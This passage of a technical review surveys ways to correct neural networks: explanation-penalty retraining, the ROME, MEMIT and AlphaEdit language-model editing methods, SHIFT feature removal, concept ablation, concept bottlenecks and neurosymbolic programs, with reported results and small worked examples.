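| ResNet-18, plaster | 33.1 → 30.3 | 76.8 → 77.1 | 83.3 → 83.4 |
| ResNet-18, artificial text | 37.6 → 16.9 | 35.6 → 75.7 | 89.5 → 84.8 |
| EfficientNet-B0, plaster | 45.6 → 34.5 | 80.1 → 80.1 | 85.4 → 84.6 |
| EfficientNet-B0, artificial text | 63.9 → 24.6 | 30.2 → 65.9 | 90.8 → 89.8 |

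The gains for plasters are small. The artificial text did far more damage, and the penalty repaired much of it in two of the networks. In VGG-16 the correction largely failed, although the explanation improved greatly. The researchers had retrained only the last layers, and they suspect this was not enough for the network to learn another way of classifying the pictures. Conversely, a method that adds the misleading feature's direction to the activations during training raised EfficientNet-B0's accuracy on the altered pictures to 79.4 per cent, while the relevance of the text stayed high. Whether a changed explanation means changed reasoning is therefore a separate question.

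Pahde and colleagues also corrected VGG-16 three times in succession, for pen marks, plasters and rulers. By the end, relevance was lower for all three features, and accuracy on the original pictures had gone from 80.1 to 79.9 per cent. They kept each earlier penalty in the loss during later rounds so that the network would not relearn the old feature.

Pahde, Wiegand and colleagues (2025), in *Ensuring Medical AI Safety*, extended the procedure to heart recordings and to vision transformers, image networks that use the same kind of architecture as large language models. They report identifying misleading features and reducing reliance on them across four medical datasets. Their main addition is a way to reduce manual labelling. A probe fitted to a few flagged examples ranks all the others, a person checks those near the top, and the corrected labels are used to fit a better probe. They warn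 that some features are hard to correct this way. A plaster may cover part of the lesion, and a network may represent the colours of a lesion together with natural variation in skin tone, so that suppressing one affects the other.

### What the person has to supply

LTN requires the most knowledge from the expert, who must be able to state the correction in logic, but the least patience, because one rule then covers all cases. Somebody must also collect examples for every concept in the rule. Wagner shows a way to reduce this work using CLIP, a model trained on pictures with captions. CLIP can compare an image with a written description, so a user can specify a concept in words instead of finding 150 pictures of it.

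Annotators can make masks by judging what is irrelevant, without a theory of the right answer. The number of masks needed depends on how training uses them. In a small test with coloured pixels, Ross and colleagues needed about a thousand annotated examples to make a network switch from one rule to another, but only 50 when every training batch included some annotated examples. If nobody knows the right reason, they suggest training a series of networks, each penalised for using the features that earlier ones relied on. An expert can then choose among them, though this selects a new network rather than revising the old one.

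Counterexamples need even less access to the model, but someone must know which alterations leave the right answer unchanged. Randomising the corner of a photograph is usually harmless, while changing a patient's age might change the correct diagnosis. CAIPI also doesn't use the explanation when the prediction is wrong. In the bank example, the model grants a loan to an earner with a home and no repaid loan. The expert would refuse this loan, but could only correct the label, with no way to record the objection to counting homes.

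People's reasons are often comparisons, which neither masks nor counterexamples capture well. *Talking Back* (2025) considers a system that questions a user who has given different labels to two similar examples. The user might answer that some property is much larger in one than in the other. Splitting this answer into separate explanations of the two examples would lose the point that their shared features don't explain the different labels.

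Feedback can also be wrong. Schramowski and colleagues point out that even scientific experts do not always know the right reasons. Their benchmark tests, like those of Stammer and colleagues, used simulated feedback, so the results provide little evidence of how well the methods tolerate mistakes.

Correcting language models this way is even harder, because a claim or an attitude has no fixed position in a text that a person could mask. Rules seem better suited to language models, but Wagner and d'Avila Garcez leave adapting their method to large language models for future research.

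### The objection that this is ordinary retraining

A sceptic can object that these methods are just retraining. Counterexamples are additional training data, and Wagner and d'Avila Garcez complained that collecting more data is an indirect remedy. *Fine-tuning of explainable CNNs for skin lesion classification based on dermatologists' feedback* (2023) describes CAIPI as enlarging the training data and then either adjusting the model or training a new one. If CAIPI trains a new model from scratch, the objection is correct, because the old network has not been revised.

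Wagner and d'Avila Garcez reply that in their cycle the extracted explanation guides the next round of training. The correction becomes part of the loss, so the training has a definite target. The coloured-pixel test of Ross and colleagues supports them. Two rules classified its pictures equally well, and ordinary training found the same one from every random start. Repeating that training would not have helped, but masking the pixels that the first rule used led the network to the second.

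*Reveal to Revise* addresses the objection more directly, because its uncorrected networks started from the same trained weights and received the same ten further passes through the data as the corrected ones. When the artificial text appeared in every picture, the corrected ResNet-18 was 40 percentage points more accurate than the uncorrected one, a difference that additional training alone can't explain. For plasters, the same comparison shows that the penalty accounts for at most three percentage points.

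## The view that weights should be edited directly

In further training, gradient descent determines which weights change. Model editing is more direct, because engineers find the weights behind a mistaken answer and calculate how to change them to correct it. Most research on model editing concerns large language models.

The usual approach is called locate-then-edit. *Are We Evaluating the Edit Locality of LLM Model Editing Properly?* (2026) explains why locating comes first. In principle, engineers could run gradient descent on two losses, one for the new fact and one for everything the model should keep. But a language model stores so much knowledge that the second loss takes a great deal of compute. A calculation confined to one small part of the network needs far less, provided that the fact depends on that part.

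### Causal tracing

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and predicts the next token. For each token it keeps a list of numbers called a hidden state. Every layer updates the hidden state by adding the output of attention, which brings in information from earlier tokens, and the output of an MLP, a small two-layer network that processes each token separately.

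Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, developed causal tracing to find out which hidden states matter when a model recalls a fact. They write a fact as a subject, a relation and an object, such as "Space Needle", "is in" and "Seattle". They then run the model three times on a prompt such as "The Space Needle is in downtown":

1. In the clean run, the model predicts "Seattle", and the researchers record every hidden state.
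2. In the corrupted run, they add random noise to the numbers that represent the subject's tokens, so the model will probably get the answer wrong.
3. In the restored run, they add the noise again but force one hidden state back to its clean value.

The total effect is the probability of "Seattle" in the clean run minus its probability in the corrupted run. The indirect effect of a hidden state is the probability in the restored run minus the probability in the corrupted run. If the probability were 0.6 in the clean run, 0.1 in the corrupted run and 0.4 in the restored run, the total effect would be 0.5 and the indirect effect of that state would be 0.3.

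Meng and colleagues averaged these effects over 1,000 facts in GPT-2 XL, a model with 1.5 billion weights. The total effect was 18.6 percentage points. Restoring a single state at layer 15, at the last token of the subject, recovered 8.7 points. States near the end of the network, just before the answer, also had a strong effect, as expected. The effect at the earlier site was surprising because that token comes before the end of the question. Restoring only MLP contributions there recovered up to 6.6 points, compared with 1.6 for attention.

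Meng and colleagues also restored a state while freezing the later MLP contributions for the same token at their corrupted values. States in the lowest layers then lost their effect, which suggests that they affect the output through the middle MLPs. Freezing attention did not have a similar effect. They concluded that the middle MLPs take in a representation of the subject and return facts about it, which attention later copies to the end of the prompt.

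The result is the location of a fact, which is a narrower kind of explanation than a rule. It is also less specific than it sounds, because the editing method that Meng and colleagues built on it doesn't trace each fact before changing it. Instead, the method edits a layer chosen in advance from average tracing results. *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (2023) gives this as layer 6 for the model GPT-J, and reports surprising differences between the layers that tracing identifies and the layers where edits work.

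### The rank-one update

The editing method, Rank-One Model Editing (ROME), changes only the second of the two weight matrices in one MLP. The first matrix and the function after it turn the hidden state into a long list of activations, k, and the second matrix, W, turns k into the MLP's output, Wk. Meng and colleagues treat W as a memory, in which k is a key that represents the subject and Wk is the value stored under that key.

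Changing a fact requires a new matrix Ŵ that returns a new value v∗ for the subject's key k∗, so that Ŵk∗ = v∗. Many matrices do this, and ROME uses the one that least disturbs the values stored under other keys. Let the columns of a matrix K be the existing keys and the columns of V their values. ROME then minimises ‖ŴK − V‖², the sum of squared errors over all existing keys, subject to Ŵk∗ = v∗.

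The solution takes a few steps. Write Ŵ = W + Δ, and assume that training has already made W the best fit to the existing pairs. The squared error that Δ adds is then exactly ‖ΔK‖², which depends on the keys only through the matrix C = KK<sup>T</sup>. C records how often and how strongly the existing keys point in each direction. The requirement on the new fact becomes Δk∗ = v∗ − Wk∗. Minimising ‖ΔK‖² under this requirement with a Lagrange multiplier, Λ, gives ΔC = Λk∗<sup>T</sup>, and therefore:

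Ŵ = W + Λ(C<sup>−1</sup>k∗)<sup>T</sup>, where Λ = (v∗ − Wk∗) / ((C<sup>−1</sup>k∗)<sup>T</sup>k∗)

The change is a rank-one matrix, which is a column of numbers multiplied by a row of numbers. Nobody has a list of all the keys in a language model, so Meng and colleagues estimate C from a sample of Wikipedia text.

In a two-dimensional example, let W and C both be the identity matrix, so the memory returns every key unchanged. The new fact has key k∗ = (1, 0), and its value should change from (1, 0) to v∗ = (0, 1). Then Λ = (−1, 1), and the edited matrix has rows (0, 0) and (1, 1). It returns (0, 1) for k∗. The key (0, 1) still returns (0, 1), because it is at right angles to k∗. But the key (0.6, 0.8), which used to return (0.6, 0.8), now returns (0, 1.4). It overlaps with k∗ by 0.6, so it receives 60 per cent of the change. If k∗ stood for the Space Needle and (0.6, 0.8) for another tower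 in Seattle, part of the edit would carry over to the model's output about that tower.

C reduces such leaks where they would do the most damage. The bank's loan unit, with weights (2, 1, 1) on steady income, repaid loan and home and a threshold of 2.5, is a matrix with a single row. Suppose the engineers want to lower the sum for an earner with a home and no repaid loan from 3 to 2.4. With the identity as C, the formula gives weights (1.7, 1, 0.7). If they calculate C from all eight combinations of inputs, it gives (1.7, 1.3, 0.7). The higher weight on a repaid loan then offsets the lower weight on income for earners who have repaid a loan and own no home, so their sum stays at 3. Both units compute the corrected rule "*a* and *b*" on 0/1 inputs without further training. Both still give home ownership a weight of 0.7, because the formula only corrects one applicant's score and doesn't take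 into account the expert's objection to counting homes.

### Finding the key and the value

In a language model, engineers first have to find the key k∗ and the value v∗. ROME computes the key by putting 50 short random texts before the subject's name, recording the MLP's activations at the last token of the name, and averaging them. Without these texts, the edit might work only when the name opens the sentence.

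The value is harder to find, since nobody knows which list of numbers represents "is in Paris". ROME replaces the MLP's output with a trial value and uses gradient descent to adjust it until the model predicts the new object. A second term in the loss penalises any change in how the model completes "Space Needle is a", which is meant to preserve what the model has learned about the kind of thing the subject is. ROME replaces the output only during this search. Once it has found v∗, it writes the change into W, and the model needs no extra components afterwards.

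Such an edit stays in every copy of the weights. It may also be detectable, because every row of the change is a multiple of the same row. *Tracing and Reversing Edits in LLMs* (2025) uses this regularity to identify the edited layer.

### What single edits achieve

Meng and colleagues tested ROME on CounterFact, their collection of 21,919 false statements, such as "Pierre Curie's area of work is medicine". False statements make a demanding test because the model initially gives the true answer a higher probability. The researchers counted an edit as successful if it made the false answer more probable than the true one, and they applied the same standard to rephrased questions. They also checked that the true answer remained more probable for neighbours, which are similar subjects that the edit should not affect.

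On 7,500 of these statements in GPT-2 XL, ROME succeeded on 100 per cent of direct questions, 96.4 per cent of rephrasings and 75.4 per cent of neighbour questions, only slightly below the unedited model's neighbour score of 78.1 per cent. Fine-tuning one layer on the new statement also succeeded on every direct question, but lowered the neighbour score to 40.4 per cent. Limiting how far fine-tuning could move the weights raised the neighbour score to 70.3 per cent, but only 48.7 per cent of rephrasings succeeded.

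These scores are somewhat lenient, because an edit passes even if the model gives a third answer a higher probability than both. Generated text is a harder test. After the edit about Pierre Curie, GPT-2 XL wrote that he collaborated with "a fellow physician", Joseph Lister, and credited him with inventing the first vaccine. It also placed the physicist Robert Millikan in astronomy, as it had before the edit. Meng and colleagues acknowledge that edited models invent plausible details of this kind. Fifteen volunteers compared texts produced after ROME and after the limited fine-tuning for 50 edits. They were 1.8 times as likely to choose ROME's text as the more consistent with the new fact, but found it somewhat less fluent.

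A bigger restriction for someone who wants to revise a network's knowledge is that ROME accepts only corrections that consist of a subject, a relation and an object. Engineers could use it to change what a model says about one loan applicant, but the rule "nobody gets a loan for owning a home" has no single subject and so no single key. Even an edit about one subject works in only one direction. Changing "The Space Needle is the iconic landmark in Seattle" doesn't change the model's answer when someone asks for Seattle's iconic landmark, which requires a second edit. Meng and colleagues present ROME as a tool for studying how models store knowledge, not as a practical way to train them.

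### Thousands of facts at once

ROME handles one fact at a time, and repeated edits interfere with one another. Meng, Sen Sharma and colleagues (2022), in *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer*, found that it worked well for up to ten facts in GPT-J, a model with six billion weights, but had begun to degrade by 32. Their alternative, MEMIT, calculates one change for a whole batch:

Δ = RK<sub>1</sub><sup>T</sup>(C<sub>0</sub> + K<sub>1</sub>K<sub>1</sub><sup>T</sup>)<sup>−1</sup>

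K<sub>1</sub> holds the keys of all the new facts, and R holds the differences between their intended and current values. C<sub>0</sub> plays the role of C, multiplied by a constant that sets how much the old knowledge counts. ROME stores the new value exactly, whereas MEMIT minimises the combined error on new and old pairs. In the two-dimensional case, with C<sub>0</sub> equal to the identity, MEMIT moves the output for k∗ only halfway, to (0.5, 0.5). The leak also halves, so the key (0.6, 0.8) now returns (0.3, 1.1).

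MEMIT also spreads each edit across several layers, so that no single matrix has to change much. Causal tracing in GPT-J pointed to the MLPs in layers 3 to 8. MEMIT first finds a hidden state at layer 8 that would make the model give the new answer. It edits layer 3 to supply a sixth of the difference between the current state and this target, measures what is still missing, edits layer 4 to supply a fifth of that, and continues until layer 8 supplies the rest. It measures again each time because a change in one layer alters the inputs of all later layers.

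With 10,000 CounterFact edits in GPT-J, MEMIT succeeded on 98.9 per cent of direct questions, while ROME scored about 50 per cent on all three tests. Fine-tuning reached 99.4 per cent on direct questions but made the model's text much more repetitive. The fluency score, which falls when text becomes repetitive, dropped from 622 to 294 with fine-tuning but only to 620 with MEMIT. On GPT-NeoX, which has 20 billion weights, MEMIT succeeded on 97.2 per cent of direct questions and 82.2 per cent of rephrasings.

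In a second test, the researchers added 10,000 real facts to GPT-J and required the model to produce the right answer outright. Accuracy rose from 26.4 to 96.7 per cent on these facts and from 25.8 to 89.7 per cent on rephrasings, while accuracy on unrelated facts barely changed, from 27.0 to 26.6 per cent. This last result is weaker evidence than it seems because, as Meng and colleagues had pointed out in the ROME paper, leaks mostly reach related subjects, so randomly chosen facts are unlikely to reveal damage.

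Some relations were harder to edit than others. For example, every method tested had difficulty changing the sport an athlete plays. Like ROME, MEMIT can edit only facts expressed as a subject, relation and object, so it cannot correct how a model follows a procedure or does arithmetic.

### Protecting what the model already knows

MEMIT balances storing new facts against preserving old ones, and this tradeoff gets worse when edits are made in a series, as corrections would be in practice. Each batch does a little damage to other facts, and *Model Editing at Scale leads to Gradual and Catastrophic Forgetting* (2024) reports that the damage keeps growing. In *AlphaEdit*, Fang, Jiang and colleagues (2024) try to prevent this damage instead of balancing it against the new facts.

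Suppose the two-dimensional memory has to preserve the value stored under (0.6, 0.8). A change Δ leaves that value alone if Δ multiplied by (0.6, 0.8) is zero, so every row of Δ must be at right angles to that key and therefore a multiple of (0.8, −0.6). One such change also stores the new fact exactly, giving an edited matrix with rows (0, 0.75) and (1, 0.25). This matrix returns (0, 1) for k∗ and still returns (0.6, 0.8) for (0.6, 0.8), but the unprotected key (0, 1) now returns (0.75, 0.25).

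AlphaEdit does this with a projection matrix, P, that removes the parts of a proposed change, Δ, that would affect a set of protected keys, K<sub>0</sub>. These keys come from 100,000 facts drawn at random from Wikipedia. The projected change satisfies ΔPK<sub>0</sub> = 0, so (W + ΔP)K<sub>0</sub> = WK<sub>0</sub>. The method can therefore drop the error on old knowledge from the quantity it minimises and keep the error on the new facts. It adds one term that keeps the change small and another that protects facts from earlier edits. Engineers need to calculate P only once for each matrix they edit.

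The proof that old knowledge survives requires free directions, and there may not be any. If the two-dimensional memory had to protect (0, 1) as well as (0.6, 0.8), no change would be permitted. In a real model, the protected keys seldom leave any direction completely unused, so Fang and colleagues count a direction as free if the keys barely use it, meaning that its eigenvalue in K<sub>0</sub>K<sub>0</sub><sup>T</sup> is below 0.01. The protection is therefore approximate, and it extends to facts outside the Wikipedia sample only if their keys resemble those in it.

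They made 2,000 edits in batches of 100. The table shows results on CounterFact for GPT-J, with the earlier tests for comparison. The unedited model's scores varied by about a point between the three tests, and the first row gives its scores from the ROME test.

| Number of edits | Method | Direct questions (%) | Rephrasings (%) | Neighbours (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Unedited model | 16.3 | 18.6 | 83.0 |
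| One at a time, tested separately | ROME | 99.9 | 99.1 | 78.9 |
| 10,000 | ROME | 50.2 | 50.4 | 50.2 |
| 10,000 | MEMIT | 98.9 | 88.6 | 73.7 |
| 2,000 in successive batches | MEMIT | 98.6 | 95.5 | 63.6 |
| 2,000 in successive batches | AlphaEdit | 99.8 | 96.4 | 75.5 |

The difference was larger on Llama 3, a newer model with eight billion weights, where AlphaEdit succeeded on 98.9 per cent of direct questions and MEMIT on 65.7 per cent. Fang and colleagues also ran six general language tests, such as judging whether a sentence is grammatical. Llama 3 kept its original performance through 3,000 edits with AlphaEdit, but its scores were approaching zero after 2,000 edits with the older methods. Adding the projection to three of those methods raised their editing scores by an average of 28 per cent.

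Still, Llama 3's score on neighbours fell from 89.5 to 67.9 per cent with AlphaEdit. This is better than MEMIT's 51.6 per cent, but a large loss for a method presented mainly as a way to preserve knowledge. Neighbours are the most likely to be affected because their keys probably overlap most with those of the edited subjects.

### Methods since AlphaEdit

Later researchers have mostly kept this framework and modified parts of it. *Generalizable Model Editing Could Be More Than Direct Generalization* (2026) traces a large family of methods back to ROME and MEMIT. Some, like AlphaEdit, add constraints so that a model can be edited many times in sequence. Others, such as IFMET and REACT, aim to keep edits effective in more complex tasks. Fang and colleagues mention AnyEdit, a 2025 method for editing knowledge of any length and format, which would remove the restriction to short facts.

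*Capacity Allocation at the Source* (2026) proposes changing only a few entries of the value that an editor tries to store. Earlier methods let the new value differ from the old one in every entry, so edits overlap more than they need to. In the two-dimensional case, suppose that changing the second entry alone were enough to express the new fact, so that v∗ could be (1, 1) instead of (0, 1). The key (0.6, 0.8) would then return (0.6, 1.4), with its first entry intact and its second still wrong. This complements AlphaEdit, which restricts the keys that a change can affect but not which entries of the value it alters.

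*Learning to Edit Knowledge via Instruction-based Chain-of-Thought Prompting* (2026) argues that locate-then-edit methods don't give a model enough understanding of a new fact to use it flexibly, and that they can't handle knowledge from news articles, which isn't already structured as triples. Its own method, CoT2Edit, builds on prompts that make a model reason step by step. The paper reports scores of 89 per cent on rephrasings and 93 per cent on neighbours in tests with tens of thousands of facts. The neighbour score is higher than any in the table above, but developers test their methods on different models and facts, so the figures don't establish which method is strongest.

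### Removing features that a person rejects

The editing methods described so far change a chosen fact without examining the reasons for the model's output. In SHIFT, a method from *Sparse Feature Circuits* (Marks, Rager and colleagues, 2024), a person first reads an explanation of what a classifier relies on, then strikes out the parts that should not matter.

Because a single neuron usually serves several purposes, Marks and colleagues explain the classifier with sparse autoencoders, networks trained to approximate a model's activations as a sum of "features", only a few of which are active at once. Their autoencoders have 64 times as many features as there are numbers in the activation, so each feature can specialise. Crowdworkers found these features significantly easier to interpret than neurons. Explanations using features were also shorter. In a test on matching verbs to subjects,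 fewer than 100 features accounted for most of the model's performance, while it took about 1,500 neurons to account for half. The features miss between 1 and 15 per cent of the variation in the activations.

SHIFT works as follows:

1. Estimate how much the classifier's accuracy would change if each feature were zero, and keep the features with large effects.
2. Have a person look at the texts that activate each of these features and decide whether it is relevant to the task.
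3. Set the irrelevant features to zero whenever the classifier runs.
4. Optionally, train the classifier further with those features still at zero.

Testing thousands of features one by one would be slow, so the first step uses gradients to estimate each feature's effect. The estimate is roughly the feature's activation multiplied by the rate at which the output changes with that activation. Marks and colleagues average that rate over ten points between zero and the actual activation, which is more accurate than measuring it once.

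The researchers tried SHIFT on a classifier that reads a short biography and decides whether its subject is a professor or a nurse. The classifier was built on Pythia-70M, a language model with 70 million weights. All the professors in the training data were men and all the nurses were women, so gender predicted the profession perfectly. The explanation contained 67 features, and the researchers judged 55 of them irrelevant, including some that promote words associated with women.

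The next table shows accuracy on a balanced set of male and female professors and nurses. "Gender" is how often the classifier's answer matches the person's gender, which would be 50 per cent if it ignored gender. "Worst group" is its lowest accuracy on any of the four groups.

| Classifier | Profession (%) | Gender (%) | Worst group (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 61.9 | 87.4 | 24.4 |
| SHIFT | 88.5 | 54.0 | 76.0 |
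| SHIFT with further training | 93.1 | 52.0 | 89.0 |
| 55 neurons chosen with balanced data | 75.5 | 73.2 | 41.5 |
| 55 features chosen with balanced data | 88.5 | 54.3 | 62.9 |
| Trained on balanced data | 93.0 | 49.4 | 91.9 |

SHIFT nearly matched a classifier trained on balanced data without using any balanced data itself. Even the further training used the same biased biographies from which the classifier had learned to rely on gender. With the gender features set to zero, the classifier evidently could not relearn that shortcut. Selecting features by human judgement worked as well as an automatic selection that had access to the right labels, and worked better for the worst group. Applying the method to neurons failed at the second step because the researchers could interpret almost none of them.

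This is the clearest case so far of a person correcting a network by editing its explanation. However, the test covered only one tiny model, two professions and a bias known in advance. SHIFT also requires a sparse autoencoder for the model, which takes a lot of compute to train, and a person can't reject anything that the autoencoder fails to capture.

The first three steps of SHIFT also intervene only at runtime, so they leave the bias in the weights. Even the optional training in the fourth step happens with the intervention switched on.

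Engineers can sometimes make such an intervention permanent by editing the weights. Suppose they want to remove the direction of a unit vector v from a hidden state h, which gives h − (v·h)v. If the next operation multiplies the hidden state by a matrix W, they can get the same result by leaving h alone and replacing W with W − (Wv)v<sup>T</sup>, another rank-one change. They would have to do this for every matrix that multiplies the hidden state. Removing SHIFT's features this way is harder because the amount to subtract depends on the feature activations the autoencoder computes for each text.

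### Ablating concepts during training

Concept ablation fine-tuning, which Casademunt and colleagues introduced in 2025, uses a temporary intervention to shape a permanent change. Its purpose is to stop a model from learning something undesirable along with a new task. *Inoculation Adapters* (2026), which compares it with a newer method, describes the procedure:

1. Fine-tune the model on the task in the ordinary way and compare its hidden states before and after.
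2. Break the differences down into directions, using either a sparse autoencoder or principal components, which are the directions that account for most of the difference.
3. Have someone interpret the directions and pick out those that represent the undesired concept.
4. Fine-tune the model again while removing these directions from its hidden states.
5. Stop removing them when the model goes into use.

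During the second round of fine-tuning, the model can't reduce its loss by using the unwanted concept, so it has to learn the task another way. The new weights work without any intervention, unlike the classifier in SHIFT.

The loan unit shows a limit of this approach. If the engineers hold home ownership at 0 during training, the weight on it does not change. This prevents a unit that starts with a weight of 0 from learning to favour homeowners, as intended, but a unit that starts with a weight of 1 will favour them again as soon as the engineers stop intervening. A deep network has many other weights that could adapt, but the procedure does not directly remove what the model had already learned. Concept ablation is therefore better suited to preventing new mistakes during further training than to correcting old ones.

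Finding the right directions may also be difficult. The fine-tuning data contain both the desired skill and the undesired trait, so the largest differences between the two sets of hidden states may reflect the skill. Removing those directions would make the task harder to learn. For its comparison, *Inoculation Adapters* took the directions from separate data that isolated the undesired trait. These directions are cleaner, but someone must know what the trait is before training begins, whereas the original procedure lets a person discover it by reading the directions.

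## The view that correctable knowledge belongs in a separate, readable part

Some researchers keep the knowledge that people may want to correct in a separate, readable part of the system, and use a neural network for tasks whose steps nobody can put into words, such as recognising things in a photograph. A correction then changes a named number, a line of a program or an entry in a memory instead of opaque weights.

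### Concept bottlenecks

In *Concept Bottleneck Models* (2020), Koh, Nguyen and colleagues split a classifier into two stages. A concept network, g, scores an image x on a list of concepts that experts chose. A label stage, f, then predicts the answer from those scores alone, so the output is f(g(x)). Engineers can convert an ordinary network by resizing one layer to have one unit per concept and adding a loss that trains each unit to match its concept. Lee and colleagues point out that the training data must then include concept labels as well as answers, and those labels may not exist for a given task.

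Suppose the bank receives loan applications as scanned documents. A concept network scores each application for steady income (*a*), repaid loan (*b*) and home (*c*), and the loan unit decides from these scores. If the network misclassifies a rental contract as proof of ownership, a clerk can set *c* to 0 and rerun the loan unit, which is called a test-time intervention.

Koh and colleagues tried such interventions on two tasks. One was grading arthritis in knee X-rays from 0 to 3, using ten concepts such as bone spurs and a narrowed joint space. The other was identifying 200 species of bird from 112 attributes such as wing colour. Networks with a bottleneck lost little accuracy. Their typical error on the X-rays was 0.42 grades, against 0.44 for an ordinary network. The best of them misidentified 19.9 per cent of the birds, against 17.5 per cent for an ordinary network.

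The researchers then simulated an expert's corrections by replacing some of the predicted concepts with the recorded true values. Correcting two of the ten X-ray concepts reduced the error from over 0.4 to about 0.3. Accuracy on the birds also rose substantially, but only after they corrected several groups of attributes. Koh and colleagues call the bird results optimistic, because their simulated expert never makes a mistake and they assume that all birds of a species share the same attributes.

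Whether an intervention helps depends on how the two stages were trained. Koh and colleagues compared three schemes:

- Independent training fits the label stage to the true concept values.
- Sequential training fits the concept network first, then fits the label stage to its scores.
- Joint training fits both stages at once, minimising the error on the answers plus λ times the error on the concepts.

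On the X-rays, the independent model performed slightly worse than the others without corrections but best when all ten concepts were corrected, because its label stage had been trained on the true concept values. Joint training with a small λ allows the network to distort its concept scores in ways that help it predict the label. With λ at 0.01, replacing those scores with the true values slightly increased the error on the X-rays, so correcting a unit named after a concept can make the predictions worse.

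### Making a correction last

An intervention affects only one case. If the bank's network misreads a similar contract the next day, the clerk has to correct it again. *Learning to Intervene on Concept Bottlenecks* (Steinmann, Stammer and colleagues, 2023) adds a memory that stores corrections and reapplies them to similar cases.

For each correction, the memory stores the corrected concept values and an encoding of the image, which is the list of activations entering the concept network's last layer. When a new image arrives, the system finds the stored encoding closest to the new one. If the distance between them is within a set threshold, the system applies the stored correction. Otherwise it leaves the concepts unchanged. With a low threshold, the system rarely applies a correction, but with a high one it overwrites concepts that the network had got right. The researchers choose the highest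 threshold at which the stored corrections do not reduce accuracy.

They tested the memory on distorted bird photographs and on two tasks that involved telling odd digits from even ones. In one digit task they had removed 95 per cent of the nines from the training data, and in the other the digits had misleading colours. They simulated corrections from the true labels, and the table compares the memory with further training on the same corrections.

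| Task | Original accuracy (%) | With memory (%) | With further training (%) | Mistakes that received a stored correction (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distorted birds | 64.8 | 69.1 | 74.7 | 13 |
| Digits with few nines | 91.2 | 94.0 | 91.8 | 36 |
| Digits with misleading colours | 68.6 | 74.9 | 88.1 | 27 |

On the bird photographs that the memory selected, accuracy rose from 5.0 to 88.7 per cent. But this was an easy test, because the stored corrections came from undistorted versions of the same photographs, and the memory still missed most of the mistakes. Steinmann and colleagues designed it to be cautious, and it reapplied corrections to only about 1 to 3 per cent of the cases that the network had got right. It also depends on mistakes that resemble one another, so it made no corrections on ordinary digits, where the few errors were unrelated.

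Further training did better on two of the three tasks, but it takes computation and leaves no record of what changed. With the memory, the concept network's weights never change, and a correction that turns out to be wrong can be deleted.

### Removing a concept from the label stage

Interventions are no help to the lending expert, who objects to counting homes even when the network has read *c* correctly. The weight on *c* has to change instead. Yuksekgonul, Wang and Zou (2022), in *Post-hoc Concept Bottleneck Models*, make this kind of correction possible in networks that have already been trained without a bottleneck. Their method has three steps:

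1. For each concept, fit a concept probe to the network's activations, usually from 50 pairs of images with and without the concept. The probe gives a direction, c<sub>i</sub>.
2. Score each image on the concept by projecting its activations, h, onto this direction: (h · c<sub>i</sub>) / ‖c<sub>i</sub>‖².
3. Fit a new label stage to the scores, usually a linear one with few non-zero weights, and leave the rest of the network as it is.

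A person can then read which concepts count towards each class and remove some. The researchers tested this in ten situations where the training data paired a class with a misleading concept. In one, every training photograph of a table also showed a dog, while the tables in the test had no dogs. They set the weight of "dog" for the class "table" to 0. Removing a large weight lowers a class's score relative to other classes, so they also tried scaling up its remaining positive weights to restore the total. If "dog" had a weight of 0.6, "chair" 0.3 and "wood" 0.1, the last two would become 0.75 and 0.25.

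Removing the weight raised average accuracy from 65.6 to 68.6 per cent, and removing it with rescaling raised accuracy to 75.0 per cent. Further training on images like those in the test raised it to 85.9 per cent. Removal with rescaling thus achieved almost half that improvement without new images, though somebody had to know which concept was misleading.

In a second experiment, thirty volunteers who worked in machine learning had to find the misleading concepts themselves. For each of nine classifiers, they saw the ten concepts with the largest positive weights for the affected class. On average, they removed 3.65 concepts and took 34 seconds per classifier. Accuracy on the affected class rose from 62.0 to 71.9 per cent, whereas removing the same number of concepts at random lowered it to 60.4 per cent. Every volunteer raised the average accuracy, but only eight improved all nine classifiers.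 These figures do not show whether the edits harmed the other classes.

This is a restricted form of write-back. The edit changes weights in the model that people will use, and anyone who rereads the label stage finds the corrected statement. But the readable label stage replaces the network's original one and can be much less accurate. On CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, accuracy fell from 70.1 to 52.0 per cent with 170 concepts. It fell far less on a skin-lesion task, even with only eight medical concepts.

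To recover the lost accuracy, Yuksekgonul and colleagues add a residual part that predicts directly from the network's activations and corrects the readable stage's errors. This raises accuracy on CIFAR-100 to 68.0 per cent. However, the residual part can still use a concept that a person has removed. Adding the residual part reduced the gain from removing and rescaling from 9.3 points to 5.8 in the ten-situation test, but barely changed the gain in the volunteers' test.

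*Debugging Concept Bottleneck Models through Removal and Retraining* (2025) describes a method in which an expert marks the misleading concepts in a post-hoc model, and the model's linear layer is then retrained while the network underneath stays frozen. The paper reports that the method consistently does better than both the original model and standard retraining.

### Neural predictions in an explicit program

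Like the single loan unit, a linear label stage cannot represent "a repaid loan or a home, but not both", but a logic program can. In systems such as DeepProbLog, a network supplies the probabilities of statements called neural predicates, and the program combines those probabilities according to its rules.

The bank's program might have two rules, "*a* and *b* imply a loan" and "*a* and *c* imply a loan". Suppose the network gives an applicant probabilities of 0.9 for a steady income (*a*), 0.8 for a repaid loan (*b*) and 0.5 for a home (*c*), and the program treats the three as independent. At least one of *b* and *c* holds with probability 1 − 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.9, so the applicant qualifies with probability 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81. If the expert deletes the second rule, the probability of qualifying falls to 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72. The change needs no training and also affects any rule that depends on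 the loan.

In *Challenges, Opportunities, and Misconceptions in Neurosymbolic AI*, Marra, Genevès and colleagues (2026) describe this as a way for people to trace a prediction, correct the symbols behind it and possibly fine-tune the network so that it does not repeat the mistake. They add that such an explanation is faithful only to the explicit computation. It does not explain how the network arrived at its 0.8 for a repaid loan.

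That gap can make a correct rule dangerous. Marra and colleagues discuss a driving system that must stop for red lights and for pedestrians. Both lead to the same decision, so a network trained only on the decisions may learn to classify pedestrians as red lights. The car still stops whenever it should, so nobody notices the error. If engineers then add a correct rule that emergency vehicles may cross red lights, an ambulance with this network could drive into pedestrians, because the network's "red light" symbol also covers them.

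The rules may constrain those meanings very little. In a second example, a network is given three pictures of digits, and the only rule is that the digits it assigns to the first two must add up to the digit it assigns to the third. It can satisfy this rule by classifying every picture as 0. Concept labels exclude such solutions, but somebody has to provide them.

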